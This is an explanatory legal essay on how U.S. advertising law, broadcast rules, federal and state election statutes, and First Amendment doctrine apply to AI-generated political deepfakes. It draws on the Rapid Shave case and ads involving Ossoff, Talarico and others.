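Colgate-Palmolive and its advertising agency, Ted Bates, made three one-minute television commercials for a shaving cream called Rapid Shave. An announcer promised to prove its moisturising power on "tough, dry sandpaper". Viewers saw the cream go onto a rough surface and a razor immediately shave it clean. The surface was actually plexiglass covered with sand. Rapid Shave could shave real sandpaper of that kind, but only after soaking it for about 80 minutes. On television, real sandpaper would also have looked like plain coloured paper.

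An FTC hearing examiner dismissed the complaint because he thought neither the soaking time nor the plexiglass was material. The commissioners overruled him and found two deceptions, one about how fast the cream worked and one about what viewers were watching. A federal appeals court agreed about the first but twice refused to enforce the Commission's order against undisclosed props, reasoning that a prop deceives nobody if the product really performs as shown.

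When *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965) reached the Supreme Court, only the prop was still in dispute. The Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Earl Warren, accepted that the commercials made three representations: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had verified this, and that viewers were seeing the actual experiment. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the first two were true. It held that the third was false and was a material deception on its own.

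The companies had argued that buyers care whether a shaving cream works, and that how an advertiser shows this does not matter. The Supreme Court ruled that sellers may not use a falsehood to get around buyers' preferences, even irrational ones. A shop may not invent a higher "original" price for goods that are worth what it charges, and a manufacturer may not sell reprocessed goods as new even if they are just as good. The justices thought Rapid Shave's commercials were indistinguishable from a false testimonial. Even if the product is excellent, a seller who invents praise from a respected source tells the public they can rely on something besides his word, and Colgate had done the same by inviting viewers to trust their own eyes.

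The ruling still allowed advertisers to use props that were not offered as proof of a claim. The appeals court had worried about a commercial that used mashed potatoes in place of ice cream. The Supreme Court replied that the advertiser could show happy actors eating the potatoes, but that the commercial would become deceptive if it invited viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture and full colour for themselves. Advertisers could also use simulated demonstrations if they disclosed them. Colgate and Bates objected that disclosure was impractical. The Court expected the "ingenious advertising world" to find a way, and said that if it could not, television was the wrong medium for that kind of commercial.

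### If a senator were a product

A deepfake of a politician can work much like the sandpaper test, by giving viewers apparent proof of something they might not believe on an opponent's word. In November 2025, Mike Collins was one of three Republicans competing to run against Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who had voted against ending a federal government shutdown. Collins's campaign animated Ossoff's official portrait and gave it a synthetic copy of his voice. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025), a column by Patricia Murphy, quotes the script. The synthetic Ossoff says he just voted to keep the government shut down. He says he has heard that this will hurt farmers, but he has "only seen a farm on Instagram". He doubts that people who rely on food assistance attend his fundraisers in New York or California, "so who cares?"

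Under the Supreme Court's method, the video makes three representations. The first is that Ossoff voted to keep the government closed, which is true. The second is that he does not care about farmers or poor people, which Collins was free to allege as an opinion. The third is that viewers are watching Ossoff admit it, which is false. In a shaving cream ad, the third alone would be enough to make the ad deceptive, however fair the other two were. The El-Sayed ad's sponsors' defence that their fabricated picture was grounded in his record fails for the same reason.

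Collins would have two better defences. One is that the words are so extravagant that no reasonable viewer would believe them. Murphy thought they left some doubt about whether the video was authentic, but she had looked for it because a friend had phoned, incredulous that Ossoff would say such things. One friend's reaction does not show that the video would mislead a significant minority of Georgians. CBS News' *Can you spot an AI political ad?* reports that most of the voters its Atlanta reporters interviewed could not tell when a political ad used AI, but such interviews are weak evidence, and the Commission would probably want a proper survey of how people understood this video. The Republican operatives who told Axios that most voters can now tell real from fake would not have helped Collins much, because an ad can be deceptive even if most people are not fooled.

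The other defence is that the video carried a disclaimer. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, phone viewers could see it only by opening the video in full screen and tapping again to remove a caption that covered it. The Commission has rejected disclaimers that were easier to find. Stacy Garrity's ad would have a stronger defence, because the synthetic Shapiro says aloud that AI made the ad.

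For a senator, the material facts are those likely to affect voters' choices, which presumably include how he votes and whose interests he cares about. The video concerned both. The FTC would presume materiality anyway, because Collins's staff wrote the words and knew that Ossoff had not said them. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025), the campaign says it was "very pleased our ad got people talking" about Ossoff and the shutdown. That shows the video attracted attention, but not that it changed votes. A year later Ossoff won easily, according to NPR's *Jon Ossoff wins reelection in Georgia, easily defeating Republican Mike Collins* (2026). Neither the attention nor the election result would matter much to the FTC, which asks whether an ad was likely to affect people's choices.

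The test protects the audience. Ossoff's own grievance, that someone put contemptible words in his mouth, belongs to the law of defamation.

### Endorsements, reviews and impersonation

Three sets of FTC rules cover practices closer to what AI can do in a campaign. The Commission's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the deception test applies to testimonials. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. The ad must clearly disclose any connection between the endorser and the seller, such as payment, that the audience would not expect and might care about. The guides also cover endorsers who only appear to be people, so they still apply when a company invents its customers.

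In 2024 the Commission added a binding rule on reviews and testimonials. It forbids businesses to create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. The Commission said the ban covers such reviews when AI writes them. For example, a company could not have software text people as "Sarah", an invented happy customer. The Commission can seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break the rule.

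A second rule from 2024 forbids anyone to pose as a business, a government body or an officer of either in a way that is false and material. The Commission wrote it mainly to stop fraud, such as calls from people pretending to be tax officials. Its wording covers officials at every level of government, so a company that used a synthetic Senator Ossoff to sell insurance could well break it. Using a challenger who held no office might not. In the same year, the Commission proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, but the general ban on deception would already cover most such ads.

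These rules show why another Georgia ad from the same month is questionable. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Politically Georgia* (2025) reports that a super PAC supporting Chris Carr for governor used AI to invent two sports podcast hosts, "JT" Todd and Jeff Walker, who banter about the race in an ad with no AI disclaimer. Someone familiar with the ad told the newspaper that using AI characters was no different from hiring actors to read the same lines. For a commercial ad, that would be a good defence if viewers understood that the hosts were characters, like the actors with the mashed potatoes. It would fail if viewers thought Todd and Walker were real podcasters giving their own opinions of Carr, because the ad would then be a false testimonial, even with human actors.

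### Why campaigns escape

None of this binds campaigns, because the ban on deceptive practices applies only to those "in or affecting commerce", and a candidate who asks for votes is not selling anything. A policy statement by the FTC (2016) on advertising likewise covers only commercial speech that the agency has authority to regulate. Companies that sell AI tools to campaigns are in commerce, so the FTC can act if they deceive their clients, but it cannot regulate the messages that those clients send to voters.

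Congress could not simply rewrite the statute to include politics, because the Constitution gives political speech much stronger protection than commercial speech. The Supreme Court set out the weaker protection for commercial speech in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned electric utilities from running ads that promoted the use of electricity. The Court struck down the ban but said that governments can prohibit commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. They can restrict other commercial speech only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

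Limits on the content of political speech usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a limit serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Unlike commercial advertising, political speech does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Courts have cited this principle in ruling against some state laws on election deepfakes.

The justices in *Central Hudson* gave two reasons for treating sellers differently. Sellers know their products well enough to judge whether their claims are accurate, and they have such a strong financial motive to advertise that a slightly overbroad rule is unlikely to stop them. Both reasons apply to the Collins video. His staff must have known that Ossoff never spoke the words they wrote for him, and candidates also have strong motives to keep talking. The reasons are much less convincing when a candidate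 predicts how an opponent's tax plan will affect wages, because nobody can check the prediction in advance and a cautious candidate might prefer to say nothing.

### What television stations may refuse

Television stations cannot correct deceptive ads from candidates either. Section 315 of the Communications Act (*Candidates for public office* in the U.S. Code) requires a station that lets one candidate use its airtime to give the candidate's rivals an equal opportunity, and it gives the station "no power of censorship" over what any of them broadcasts. Federal candidates also have a right to reasonable access to commercial stations, as Taylor explains in *Can TV stations restrict the content of political ads*. Stations may decline to sell ads to candidates for state and local office, but they cannot edit the ads they accept.

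The leading case, *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), began in 1956, when US Senate candidate A. C. Townley gave a speech on the North Dakota station WDAY. He accused his opponents and the local Farmers Union of conspiring to establish a "Communist Farmers Union Soviet" in the state. The union sued both Townley and the station for libel. The Supreme Court ruled that WDAY was not allowed to cut the accusation and therefore could not be liable for it. Four justices dissented on liability, which they thought state law should decide, but agreed that the station had no right to censor him.

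Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion explained why stations make poor judges of what candidates say. It is rarely clear whether a statement is defamatory, and a station would have to decide mid-campaign without enough time or information. To be safe, it might reject anything faintly objectionable. A partisan station could also use libel as a pretext for silencing a candidate it disliked. No court could reverse the station's decision before the vote.

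Ads by outside groups have no such protection. ClickOnDetroit's *TV stations can't censor or refuse to air political ads* (2024) notes that the rule covers only candidates, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, does not check whether either kind of ad is accurate. A station can refuse a super PAC's deepfake. It may also have to answer for one it accepts, since WDAY escaped liability only because the law had left it no choice. An identical video from the candidate's own campaign would have to run. The sponsor's identity therefore matters more on television than the content of the ad. (The rule does not apply to social media, so X was free to remove the Ossoff video that Collins posted there.)

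The statute gives candidates a financial reason to identify themselves. It entitles them to a station's lowest rates in the weeks before an election, whether or not their ads are true. But to get those rates, a federal candidate whose television ad refers to an opponent must include a picture of himself and a printed statement that he approved the ad, both for at least four seconds.

In 2026 the boundary between candidates and outside groups became less clear. LexBlog's *More Political Ads at Lowest Unit Rates* (2026) reports that FCC staff extended candidates' rates to ads that parties coordinate with them, but did not explain whether the ban on censorship also covers those ads. If it does, stations will have to run deepfakes from party committees too. Law360's *High Court Puts 4th Circ. Political Ad Rate Ruling On Ice* reports that the Supreme Court stayed a lower court's order for the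 FCC to review a staff decision that gave the lowest rates to committees tied to candidates.

Another dispute concerned who counts as a candidate. In September, Public Citizen's *Complaint Against Broadcasters Airing President Donald Trump's Campaign Commercials* (2026) argued that stations could refuse a set of White House ads because Trump was not running for office. The National Association of Broadcasters (2026) raised a more radical objection in July, telling the FCC that the duty to give candidates equal opportunities violates the First Amendment. The ban on censorship is a proviso to that duty, so a court that accepted the argument would have to decide whether the ban could survive without the duty.

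### Should commercial standards apply to politics?

It seems perverse that a company may not fake a shaving cream demonstration while a Senate candidate may fake a confession. The contrast is even harder to justify under the FTC's own reasoning. The FTC is slower to act when a product is cheap, easy to evaluate and frequently bought, because a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie. Voters choose a senator only once every six years, find his work hard to evaluate and cannot remove him before his term ends. Todd Jones, a Georgia legislator who endorsed Collins but also sponsored a bill against deceptive deepfakes, told Murphy that voters have to know what a candidate "actually believes".

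Officials could apply the lesson of the Rapid Shave case without ruling on every political claim. They could ask only whether Collins had presented an invented scene as a real one, and leave open whether Ossoff had failed Georgia's farmers. The first question can usually be settled from the record. Such a rule would not affect cartoons, the Tooth Fairy or most dramatisations, because their makers do not offer them as proof that something happened.

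Applying the full FTC test to political ads would be much more dangerous. In June 2026, Ossoff's campaign released an ad saying Collins had "admitted" that Trump was in the Epstein files. PolitiFact's *Did Mike Collins admit that Trump was in the Epstein files?* found that Collins had speculated that he was, but had said this was logical because Trump had flagged Epstein's criminal behaviour. By leaving that out, the ad gave the impression that Collins suspected Trump of crimes. It did so without a deepfake, which Ossoff had pledged not to use. PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly False", and a regulator who looked at net impression might well call it deceptive. Campaigns use selective quotations like this all the time, and if each were a possible offence, both parties would file complaints every day.

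Somebody would then have to choose which complaints to pursue. The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, and in the Rapid Shave case the Supreme Court told judges to give great weight to the Commission's findings on deceptive advertising, because they depend so heavily on "inference and pragmatic judgment". That deference is reasonable for a shaving cream ad, but an administration with the same latitude over its opponents' ads could do a great deal of harm without ever bringing a plainly dishonest case. The Court also thought it fair that advertisers who deliberately go close to the line should risk crossing it. Candidates who heeded that warning would avoid making some true accusations.

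The process is also slow. The FTC (1961) issued its Rapid Shave complaint in January 1960 and its decision in December 1961, and the Supreme Court did not rule until April 1965. To stop a deepfake before an election, a regulator would have to act within days, making the kind of hurried judgment that Justice Black did not trust stations to make.

These objections apply much less to a narrow rule against fabricated footage than to a general ban on misleading political ads. But an official would still have to decide whether reasonable viewers took a scene for real and whether they were likely to notice the disclaimer. In Collins's video, the caption over the disclaimer makes that decision fairly easy. A deadpan parody that fooled one viewer in ten would be harder to judge, and the official would have to judge it while the person who appointed her was campaigning for one side.

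## What do election laws require of AI-made ads?

In June 2026, the law firm Wiley Rein advised campaigns in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that federal law did not yet regulate political deepfakes. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reported that this was still true in late October. States have passed their own laws, which differ so much that an ad can be legal in one state and a crime in another.

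### Attempts at a federal rule

The federal law that comes closest to regulating AI-made ads is a ban on fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority. Congress passed it after Watergate, in which Richard Nixon's operatives sent out a smear letter on a Democratic rival's stationery. Under the ban, federal candidates and people who work for them may not fraudulently claim to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, to write a rule applying the ban to deepfakes. The commissioners declined in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation confirming that the ban covers fraud committed by any means, including AI.

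The interpretation helps only where the ban already applied. Mike Collins posted the fake Ossoff video as his own campaign's work, so he could argue that he had made Ossoff appear to speak but had never claimed to speak for him. Public Citizen argued in its petition that faking an opponent's words is a way of speaking on his behalf. Under either reading, the ban does not cover most outside groups, because it applies only to candidates and their staff and agents, apart from a separate provision on fundraising. The FEC also lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and could not open a case for months.

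In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring stations to ask buyers of political airtime whether their ads contained AI-generated content. If they did, stations would have had to tell the audience and note it in their public files. Stations would still have had to run candidates' deepfakes, and the proposal did not cover online ads. Brendan Carr, a commissioner who opposed it, became chairman in January 2025, and the proposal has not become a rule.

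A Senate committee approved two bills in May 2024. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates, and the AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required disclaimers. Neither reached a vote of the full Senate. Supporters reintroduced the ban in 2025, again without success.

### How many states have a law

Texas passed the first state law on election deepfakes in 2019. Only five states had one before 2024, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, but the number has since grown so fast that published totals soon go out of date. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* lists 28 states as of 9 January 2026. The latest total is 31, from MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, which includes maps dated July 2026. Most of the increase comes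 from new legislation. Vermont, Maine, Tennessee, Maryland and Louisiana passed their first such laws in the first half of 2026.

Adding those five to 28 gives 33, so the trackers must also count differently. A federal court struck down Hawaii's law early in 2026, but MultiState appears to keep states on its list after courts block their laws. Trackers also differ on whether to include laws that are not specifically about elections. WashU Law's *Political Media* includes New Jersey, which has criminal penalties for deepfakes in general, while Public Citizen does not count New Jersey as having an election law. The bill-by-bill list in Public Citizen's *Tracker*, updated to 15 June, also comes to 31 states without Hawaii and Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. The two totals match partly by luck, since they seem to cover slightly different sets of states.

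Georgia is on neither list. A bill passed both chambers there in 2025 but failed in January 2026, so Collins's video broke no state law on election deepfakes.

### Bans and disclosure mandates

Most of these states require disclosure. A few instead ban deceptive deepfakes near an election, even labelled ones. MultiState lists Maryland, Texas and Minnesota in this group. Michigan has one law that bans such deepfakes unless they are labelled, and another that requires a notice on AI-made ads in general.

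| Law | Approach | What it covers | When it applies | Effect of a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (2019) | Ban | Video made to deceive that shows a real person doing something that did not happen | 30 days before an election | No exception |
| Minnesota (2023, amended 2024) | Ban | Realistic video, audio or images of someone who did not consent | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and again once absentee voting starts | No exception |
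| Michigan, deepfake law (2024) | Ban unless labelled | AI-made video, audio or images that a reasonable person would believe | 90 days before an election | Legal if the notice runs throughout a video and states that the events did not occur |
| Michigan, ad notice (2024) | Disclosure mandate | Paid political ads with substantially AI-made images, audio or video | Any time | Required on screen and aloud |
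| Arizona (2024) | Disclosure mandate | Deceptive deepfakes of a candidate on the ballot | 90 days before an election | Legal if the notice is clear and mentions AI |
| California, AB 2355 (2024) | Disclosure mandate | Committees' ads with AI-generated or substantially altered content | Any time | Required, in fixed words |
| Vermont (2026) | Disclosure mandate | Deceptive and fraudulent synthetic media about an election | 90 days before an election | Required, in words stating that the events did not occur |

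State deepfake laws differ in the media they cover and the people they protect. The deepfake provision in the Texas Legislature's *Election Code* covers only video, not cloned voices on the radio or fabricated photographs. *Texas Did It First* (Guidry, 2024) mentions a witness who urged Texas legislators to extend it to other media. The Minnesota Legislature's *609.771 Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* includes pictures and sound if they are realistic enough to convince a reasonable person, and it protects anyone who appears in a deepfake. The Arizona Legislature's *16-1024. Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions* protects only candidates on the ballot, so an ad about the Maine governor's race that featured a fake Barack Obama would have been legal there without a label.

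The notice requirement in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* is much broader, because it applies even if an ad deceives no one. A campaign that replaces stock footage of a handshake with AI-generated footage may have to label the ad if it runs in Michigan. California's requirement likewise applies to committees' ads with any image, audio or video that AI generated or substantially altered, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB2355 Political Reform Act of 1974* (2024).

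Minnesota's law requires the least proof of a sponsor's state of mind. Prosecutors must show that the sponsor knew the item was a deepfake, or recklessly disregarded the possibility, and meant to injure a candidate or influence the election. Almost every attack ad meets that last condition. Texas requires proof that someone meant to fool voters, which Minnesota does not. The deepfake law in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* requires the most proof. The sponsor must know the scene is false, intend to harm a candidate, and intend to change votes by making people believe the scene happened. The harm and the deception must also be reasonably likely.

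A campaign that sincerely expected viewers to get the joke has a defence in Texas and Michigan, even if some viewers missed it. Minnesota's law depends less on what the campaign expected than on whether a reasonable person would have been fooled. Minnesota's ban does not apply when the person depicted has agreed, so a candidate can clone her own voice there. She could also do this in Michigan, but a paid ad made substantially with the clone would need a notice.

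**Timing.** Legislators limit these laws to a pre-election window because a deepfake released on the last weekend leaves no time for a reply. The most common window is 90 days. Colorado uses 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election, according to MultiState. Because so many people now vote early, a short window can miss deepfakes that reach them before they vote. Minnesota therefore starts its window when absentee voting starts, which was 18 September for the November 2026 election. The Texas window did not open until 4 October.

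The wording of a disclaimer can matter as much as its size. California requires committees to use the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" (Public.Law, *Government Code section 84514*). Vermont's disclaimer must also state that the item "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur" (State and Federal Communications, 2026). Someone who reads California's might suppose that AI had only adjusted the lighting, whereas Vermont's makes clear that the candidate never did what the video shows.

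The two Michigan laws differ in the same way. The "in whole or in part" notice on the El-Sayed ad looks like an attempt to satisfy the campaign finance law, which requires four seconds of text and a spoken statement of at least three seconds. It would not have satisfied the deepfake law, which requires the notice to tell viewers that the events did not occur and to stay on screen for the whole video. If the sponsor altered an existing recording or picture, the ad must also direct people to the original, which is sensible because it lets voters see what the candidate actually said.

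**Exemptions.** Arizona's law and Michigan's campaign finance law explicitly exempt satire and parody. Texas and Minnesota do not, but Guidry argues that the Texas law doesn't cover parody because its makers do not intend to deceive. Minnesota exempts broadcasters when federal law requires them to air a candidate's deepfake. Michigan's notice requirement exempts stations paid to run an ad and news programmes that make clear the clip is inaccurate. Arizona's notice requirement exempts online platforms.

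Texas prosecutors can charge only someone who both made a deepfake and caused its publication, so a group that only reposts one probably can't be charged. Minnesota's and Michigan's deepfake laws cover anyone who knowingly spreads a deepfake and meets the laws' other conditions. In both states, the attorney general, the person depicted and injured candidates can ask a court to stop the deepfake from being spread. Michigan also lets organisations that represent deceived voters do this.

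Michigan does not allow plaintiffs to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued while a case is pending. They must first win the case, which requires clear and convincing evidence that the sponsor knew the scene in the ad was false. A candidate who sued in October would be unlikely to get an order before the vote. This protects sponsors from rushed rulings that block legal ads, but it also leaves illegal ads on the air.

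Arizona offers candidates a faster but weaker remedy. The Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions* lets a candidate ask a judge to declare that a video is an impersonation, and requires the judge to rule within two working days. The candidate can show the ruling to reporters and voters but, as a public figure, cannot get damages or an order to remove the video.

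**Penalties.** Breaking the Texas law is a misdemeanour that can bring a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. In Minnesota, a first offence can bring 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offence within five years can bring five years and $10,000. A candidate for state or local office convicted in Minnesota also loses the nomination or the office, which is probably a greater deterrent than the fine. California's political ethics commission can impose penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, according to the legislative digest in Jennifer McGrath's *AB 2355 Political Reform Act of 1974* (2024). Michigan's fine for leaving the notice off an ad is at most $250 the first time and $1,000 after that. Sponsors spend far more than that on the average unlabelled AI ad, so a campaign could treat the fines as a small production cost unless they accumulate.

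### One ad under four laws

Axios reported on 9 September that Ken Paxton had recently released an AI-generated ad against James Talarico, his Democratic opponent in the Texas Senate race. The ad opens with a synthetic Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is "nonbinary" and creates six genders. By the end he is drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. Dale Leal found the voice and image realistic but the scene implausible. Twenty seconds in, a line at the bottom of the screen discloses that AI generated "certain video content". Paxton also appears in person and says he approved the message.

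Much of the script has some basis in fact. Talarico did say that God is nonbinary, and later explained that he meant God transcends gender. He also called himself "a Christian who hates Christianity", but then said why he kept returning to the faith. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) reports that the ad takes such remarks out of context, changes some of the wording and joins them into a speech he never gave.

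Suppose a Senate candidate had run the same ad, with the same notice, in each of four states.

In **Texas**, where it actually ran, the ad was probably legal when it came out in early September, about a month before the 30-day window opened. If Paxton's campaign kept distributing it after 4 October, a prosecutor could argue that the law then applied, but would still have to prove an intent to deceive. The law has no exception for labelled videos, but Paxton could cite the label and the crayons as evidence that he was not trying to fool anyone. It is also unclear whether the law applies to Senate races. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs* reports that it covers only state-level races, but the deepfake provision itself contains no such limit, so any exclusion has to come from elsewhere in the code.

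**Minnesota** would pose the greatest legal risk to the sponsor. Its law explicitly covers candidates for federal office and would have applied to anyone who spread the ad from 18 September. The sponsor plainly knew the scene was fake and wanted to hurt an opponent. His best defence would be that no reasonable person could believe a Senate candidate had rewritten Genesis on camera. The notice might support that defence, but the law's text concerns how realistic the deepfake is, and a jury could decide that 20 seconds of a convincing face and voice were realistic enough.

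In **Michigan** the ad would have fallen within the 90-day window, which opened on 5 August. The notice would not have protected the sponsor under the deepfake law, because it appeared late and did not state that the events never occurred. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the sponsor meant people to believe the scene was real and that they were reasonably likely to do so. It would be much easier to fine the sponsor under the campaign finance law if the notice was too small, too brief or never read aloud, though he might claim the exemption for satire.

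**Arizona** also has a 90-day window, but the notice would probably do more good there. The law requires little more than a "clear and conspicuous" notice telling viewers that AI generated some of the content. A line at the foot of the screen may not be conspicuous if it appears 20 seconds late, and the Federal Trade Commission would be sceptical, judging by how it has treated small print in commercial ads. The target of the ad would face another obstacle if he asked a judge to declare it an impersonation. That procedure does not apply to satire, commentary or criticism, and a sponsor could describe nearly any attack ad as criticism.

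These answers depend only on whether Talarico did or said what viewers saw, not on whether the ad fairly described his beliefs. That makes ads with real quotations harder to judge. In an earlier ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, described by The Dallas Express, a synthetic Talarico appeared to read statements from his past. A sponsor who uses an opponent's exact words can argue that the opponent did say them. But Minnesota's law covers false conduct as well as false speech, and Talarico never gave the reading shown in the ad. The argument is weaker for Paxton, whose campaign reportedly changed the words too.

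### A police complaint in Texas

In September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor, tried to use the Texas law against her opponent, Dan Patrick. She filed a complaint with the Travis County sheriff about two of his ads that used AI-generated video of her. *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026) reports that she swore in an affidavit that the person in the video "was not actually me". Patrick's spokesman called the ads "an obvious parody" and said the campaign had not published them within 30 days of the election.

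Timing was a serious problem for Goodwin, who filed on 19 September, more than six weeks before election day. She argued that the law applied because early voting would begin on 19 October and officials were about to mail ballots. The Texas law counts from "an election" and does not mention early voting, though her argument is a good reason for a legislature to choose a longer window. Even if the timing had qualified, a prosecutor would still have had to prove that Patrick meant to deceive people rather than make fun of her.

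Patrick's campaign removed the posts the day after she filed. Goodwin's spokeswoman said this seemed like an admission of guilt, though a campaign might also delete a legal ad to end an embarrassing story. Either way, the complaint may have achieved more than a court could have in the same time. This suggests that a law that seldom leads to a conviction can still have some effect if candidates dislike being accused of a crime. The complaint might have had less effect on an outside group with no name on the ballot.

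Texas legislators had tried to strengthen the law the year before. Talarico himself sponsored a bill, *H.B. No. 2795*, that would have removed the 30-day limit, making the release date of Paxton's ad irrelevant. A separate bill would have covered images and audio as well as video in political ads. It passed the House, where one supporter argued that a deceptive ad could easily change enough votes to matter. But according to the Dallas Observer, the Senate, which Patrick controls, never assigned it to a committee.

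Most states let candidates sue over deepfakes of themselves, according to Wiley Rein, which gives candidates an option when prosecutors are reluctant to act. In Maryland, only the state can enforce the law. This spares ad sponsors lawsuits from rivals who want publicity, but it leaves candidates dependent on officials who may belong to the other party.

### Could Washington override these laws?

The federal government has come closer to blocking state laws than to replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them. The order listed some kinds of state law that the legislation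 should leave alone, such as child-safety rules, but election deepfake laws were not among them.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law; only Congress or the courts can set one aside. Private speakers and companies brought the cases in which courts blocked deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. In May 2026, Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* described the administration and some Republicans in Congress as still trying to pass a federal override. States kept legislating, and Louisiana enacted its law the following month.

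In House and Senate races, an older law, the federal campaign finance statute, may override state rules on AI-made ads. It displaces state law "with respect to election to Federal office". Courts have generally read that phrase narrowly, but a Senate candidate charged under Minnesota's law would probably rely on it.

If Congress did pass an override, its effect on these statutes would depend on how it defined an AI law. Michigan's deepfake law would be easy to override because it applies only to material that AI produced. The Texas provision does not mention AI and would apply equally to a video faked with a lookalike and ordinary editing software. Minnesota's refers only to "technical means". Other states could avoid mentioning AI to protect their laws, and they would lose little by doing so, since a faked confession that voters believe does the same harm whether AI or a human editor made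 it.

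## Which deepfake election laws survive the First Amendment?

By December 2026, federal judges had ruled against deepfake election laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, and no court appears to have upheld one on the merits. Minnesota's ban, one of the strictest, is still in force because its challengers lost on procedural grounds. The judges relied on free-speech cases that predate deepfakes, beginning with one about a man who falsely claimed to have received a medal.

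### False speech after *Alvarez*

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a water district board in California, told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. Federal prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three, but the six disagreed about the reason.

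Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the government's argument that the First Amendment does not protect false statements. The law punishes lies such as fraud, perjury and defamation because they cause some further harm, like lost money or a ruined reputation. The Stolen Valor Act punished false claims to medals no matter who heard them or whether they did any harm. Kennedy also thought the government had a less restrictive remedy. The public had already ridiculed Alvarez, and an online database of medal winners would expose anyone who told the same lie.

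Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test that weighs the harm a law does to speech against the good it does. He thought Congress could write a narrower law, such as one requiring proof of a specific harm. Congress did so in 2013, limiting the crime to lying about medals to gain money or some other tangible benefit. States have a better chance of defending their deepfake laws under Breyer's test than under Kennedy's, but Breyer was wary of applying such laws to politics. He wrote that a political lie is more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous because it could change the result of an election.

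Lower courts soon applied this reasoning to state bans on campaign lies. Minnesota had made it a crime to publish false campaign material about a ballot question, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied strict scrutiny and struck down that part of the law. Anyone could file a complaint, so opponents could use even a baseless one to make a campaign defend itself in the last weeks before a vote.

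Ohio had a similar law. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Representative Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, because he had supported the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission, and the billboard's owner refused to put up the ad. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the group could challenge the law without waiting for Ohio to prosecute it. The Sixth Circuit struck the law down two years later. It objected that the commission could announce probable cause before an election and delay its final ruling until afterwards. It also objected that the law covered trivial falsehoods and applied to businesses such as the billboard company.

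Whether Driehaus had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion depended on how one read a long and complicated statute. It is usually much easier to establish whether a senator said certain words on camera, but this has not helped the states much so far, because their laws also required a judgment about whether a video was likely to harm a candidate. That judgment can be as contentious as the one about Driehaus.

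### Lies that states can still punish

A politician can sue for defamation over a deepfake but must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Mike Collins's staff would have trouble denying that they knew Jon Ossoff had never spoken their script. But in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a made-up quotation counts as false only if it materially changes the meaning of what the person said. That would help Ossoff, who had said nothing like the deepfake's "who cares?" about people on food assistance. James Talarico would have a weaker case where Ken Paxton's ad stayed close to what Talarico really said. The Court also protects parody that nobody could reasonably take as fact. And defamation suits rarely end before the election they concern.

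Fraud is a poor fit for most campaign lies, because the victim must usually rely on the lie and lose money or property. It would cover a scammer who solicited donations with a deepfake of a candidate, but not a candidate who used a deepfake of an opponent to win votes.

States probably have the most freedom to punish lies about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states could ban messages intended to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures. But the case was about political clothing at polling places, so the remark is not binding precedent.

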